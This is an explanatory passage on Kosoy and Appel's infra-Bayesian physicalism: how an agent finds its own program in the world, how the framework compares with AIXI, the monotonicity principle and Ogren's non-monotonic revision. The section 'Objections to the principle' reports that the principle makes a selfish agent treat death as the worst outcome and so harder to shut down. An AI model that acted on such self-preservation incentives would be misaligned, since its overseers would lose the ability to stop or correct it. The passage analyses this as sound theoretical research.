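The loosely wired lamp is lit with probability at least 0.3 and dark with probability at least 0.1, whatever P returns. These minimums add up to an overlap of 0.4, in which the lamp's state gives no information about P, and the remaining 0.6 depends on P's output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the overlap is the highest probability the agent can assign to P not running.

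#### How the agent finds itself

The program can also be the agent's own, with a particular history as its input. Filan asked Kosoy how an agent locates itself in a hypothesis, and she gave the example of an agent that might see a red room. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts this, the agent takes its own program with the red room as input and compares the world in which the program returns "raise the left hand" with the world in which it returns "raise the right hand". If the two worlds differ physically, the universe runs the agent's program on the red room, so the agent will see one.

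This test replaces both halves of the bridging law. The agent's percepts are the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's program, and the effects of its actions are the differences that program's outputs make to the world. The hypothesis can therefore describe the world in purely physical terms, without specifying a port or describing a machine.

The test also replaces part of Bayes' rule. If a hypothesized universe never runs the agent's program on a red room, nothing in that universe depends on what the agent would do in one. The hypothesis therefore doesn't affect how the agent decides to act in a red room, much as if the agent had seen the room and ruled the hypothesis out.

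Suppose an anvil crushes the only processor, but the camera still sends images along its cable. According to ordinary physics, whatever the agent's program would have returned for those images makes no difference to the world. The agent can't count on seeing them, because there may be nothing running its program on them. AIXI, by contrast, could adopt an instance rule and still expect to keep seeing them.

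A hypothesis that resembles a port rule remains possible. Kosoy told Filan that the prior should initially allow all kinds of links between computations and physics, so in some hypotheses the motor cable will follow the agent's program even after the chips are destroyed. Such a hypothesis has to make an exception to the laws of physics for one cable and specify the agent's program, because no circuits are left to compute it. Kosoy and Appel make a similar argument about the towel over the camera, and estimate that a hypothesis in which the towel changes physics needs extra bits roughly equal to the length of the agent's source code.

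If they are right, the port rule, which probably had a slight advantage in length in AIXI's mixture, now faces a large penalty. But Kosoy acknowledged in the interview that she and Appel had not explicitly defined a simplicity prior for these hypotheses, so the size of the penalty is an informal estimate. The penalty is nonetheless the main reason to expect such an agent to understand what an anvil would do.

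#### Whether AIXI could discover physicalism

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, but Kosoy argues that this does not let AIXI learn to reason like a physicalist agent. A physicalist hypothesis searches the universe for the agent's source code, so it has to contain that code. No finite program computes AIXI, so the hypothesis would be infinitely long. For a computable agent it would be finite, but it might be long enough to have very little prior weight.

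Kosoy sees a way around this for an agent that can run experiments on an external computer. If the computer can run a short version of the agent's program, the hypothesis can refer to that version. In her deliberately unrealistic example, the computer has a device that determines whether any program halts, which allows a short program to implement AIXI.

An instance rule is enough for AIXI to protect its processor without becoming a physicalist, and the rule doesn't have to contain the software. Kosoy's objection shows that AIXI can't adopt the entire theory, but it doesn't establish how much weight AIXI would give this more limited rule.

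### Why death becomes the worst outcome

In the table of lamps, the agent can be certain that P is running, but never that it isn't. According to Kosoy, this is because any description of the world might leave out finer detail. If physicists found a level beneath quantum fields, processes at that level might turn out to be running programs nobody had noticed.

This affects what the agent can want, because it judges each plan by the worst case. Suppose one agent's loss is 0 if P runs and 1 if it doesn't, and another agent's losses are reversed.

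| Lamp | Worst expected loss for an agent that wants P to run | Worst expected loss for an agent that wants P not to run |
|---|---|---|
| Wired to P | 0 | 1 |
| Loosely wired to P | 0.4 | 1 |
| Not wired to P | 1 | 1 |

The agent that wants P to run has a reason to improve the wiring, but the agent that wants P not to run gains nothing by cutting the wire, because P might still be running somewhere unseen. The second agent's preference can therefore never affect what it does. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel require every loss function to obey the *monotonicity principle*: if program outputs stay the same, running more programs never makes the outcome worse.

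#### An agent that values only its own observations

Kosoy and Appel call an agent selfish if its losses depend only on its own actions and observations. To define its total loss, they take every history the agent experiences anywhere in the universe and complete any that stops early with the worst possible continuation. The total loss is then the loss of the agent's best-off copy.

In an invented example, a full life lasts three steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The agent's loss in the first step was 0.2.

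| What happens next | Loss of each copy's life | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Something destroys the only machine | 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 | 2.2 |
| The machine survives, with a loss of 0.9 per step | 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, and a copy has a loss of 0.95 per step | 2.0 and 2.1 | 2.0 |
| The same as the second row, and a copy has a loss of 0.1 per step | 2.0 and 0.4 | 0.4 |

Death counts as the worst possible future, so no amount of suffering can make it preferable. An additional copy either improves on the best life so far or changes nothing. Subtracting a constant from every reward, which could make a mortal AIXI suicidal, has no effect here, because every life counts as three steps long.

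Kosoy and Appel call this formula somewhat arbitrary, but the two conclusions don't depend on it. They hold for any selfish loss function that obeys the monotonicity principle, because a dead agent's program runs on fewer histories than a living one's, and an additional copy can only add histories.

Copies of an agent count separately only if their histories differ. Kosoy argues in the interview that the number of machines running the same program on the same input has no clear meaning. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is harder to say how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires. A selfish agent would therefore lose nothing if one of two machines with identical histories broke down, as long as the other kept running equally well.

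The definition also treats some kinds of damage as death. It includes a history only if the universe has run the agent's program on every earlier part of that history and the recorded actions are the ones the program would choose. Kosoy and Appel added these conditions because learning would be impossible if an agent had to account for simulations of itself with false memories.

In the radioactive room, however, every history after the first flipped action contains a choice that the program wouldn't have made, so none of these histories count. For the selfish agent, a single flipped action is therefore as bad as being crushed. Like hardened AIXI, it would avoid the room, but its reason is much more extreme.

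#### Objections to the principle

Kosoy and Appel find the monotonicity principle odd and point out that it makes a selfish agent harder to shut down. For an agent that cares about the world, it implies that no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything, yet people can easily imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. They also suggested that an agent should give some probability to an afterlife, because it has never died before. Death would then rank above the worst outcome, and a person who prefers death to great suffering might have a prior that favours survival in some form. This would explain the preference, but it attributes to people a belief that many of them reject.

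Kosoy and Appel also considered how much harm the principle would do in an AI that had learned a person's preferences. Such an AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and a worse future, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no incentive to do so. They warn that they may have overlooked other failures.

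### Removing the monotonicity principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) drops the principle and presents a new bridge transform, with mathematics by Kosoy. The original transform keeps every possibility in which additional programs are running unseen. The new *conservative* bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the physical world contains as little information as possible about the outputs of programs. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program isn't running.

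For the lamp that isn't wired to P, the conservative transform implies that P doesn't run. The agent that wants P not to run has a worst expected loss of 1 with the wired lamp, 0.6 with the loosely wired one and 0 with the unwired one, so it now has a reason to cut the wire.

A selfish agent can then have many more kinds of preference. Under the original principle, only its best-off copy mattered. Designers can now make it care about the average copy or the worst-off one, or count an additional miserable copy as a loss. They can also make it prefer death to some kinds of survival, so it may understand that crushing its processor would end its experiences and still choose to do it.

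This freedom has a drawback. Under the original transform, learning more about the world or mathematics never adds a possibility that the agent had excluded. Ogren shows that it can under the conservative transform. Suppose the world has only one possible physical state and the agent knows nothing about P's output. The conservative transform then implies that P isn't running. If the agent later learns that P returns 1, the transform implies that the universe settles P's output, a possibility the agent had previously excluded.

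Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. It is unknown whether it does, because neither version has a developed theory of learning. Ogren calls this lack of a theory the biggest remaining gap. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

Kosoy told Filan she hopes to prove this type of guarantee: if an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, and the agent loses almost nothing by running it, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The guarantee would not cover crushing the agent's only processor, so a physicalist agent would still have to predict the result from its prior and from safer evidence, as AIXI does. But the physicalist agent's prior would probably favour the correct answer.
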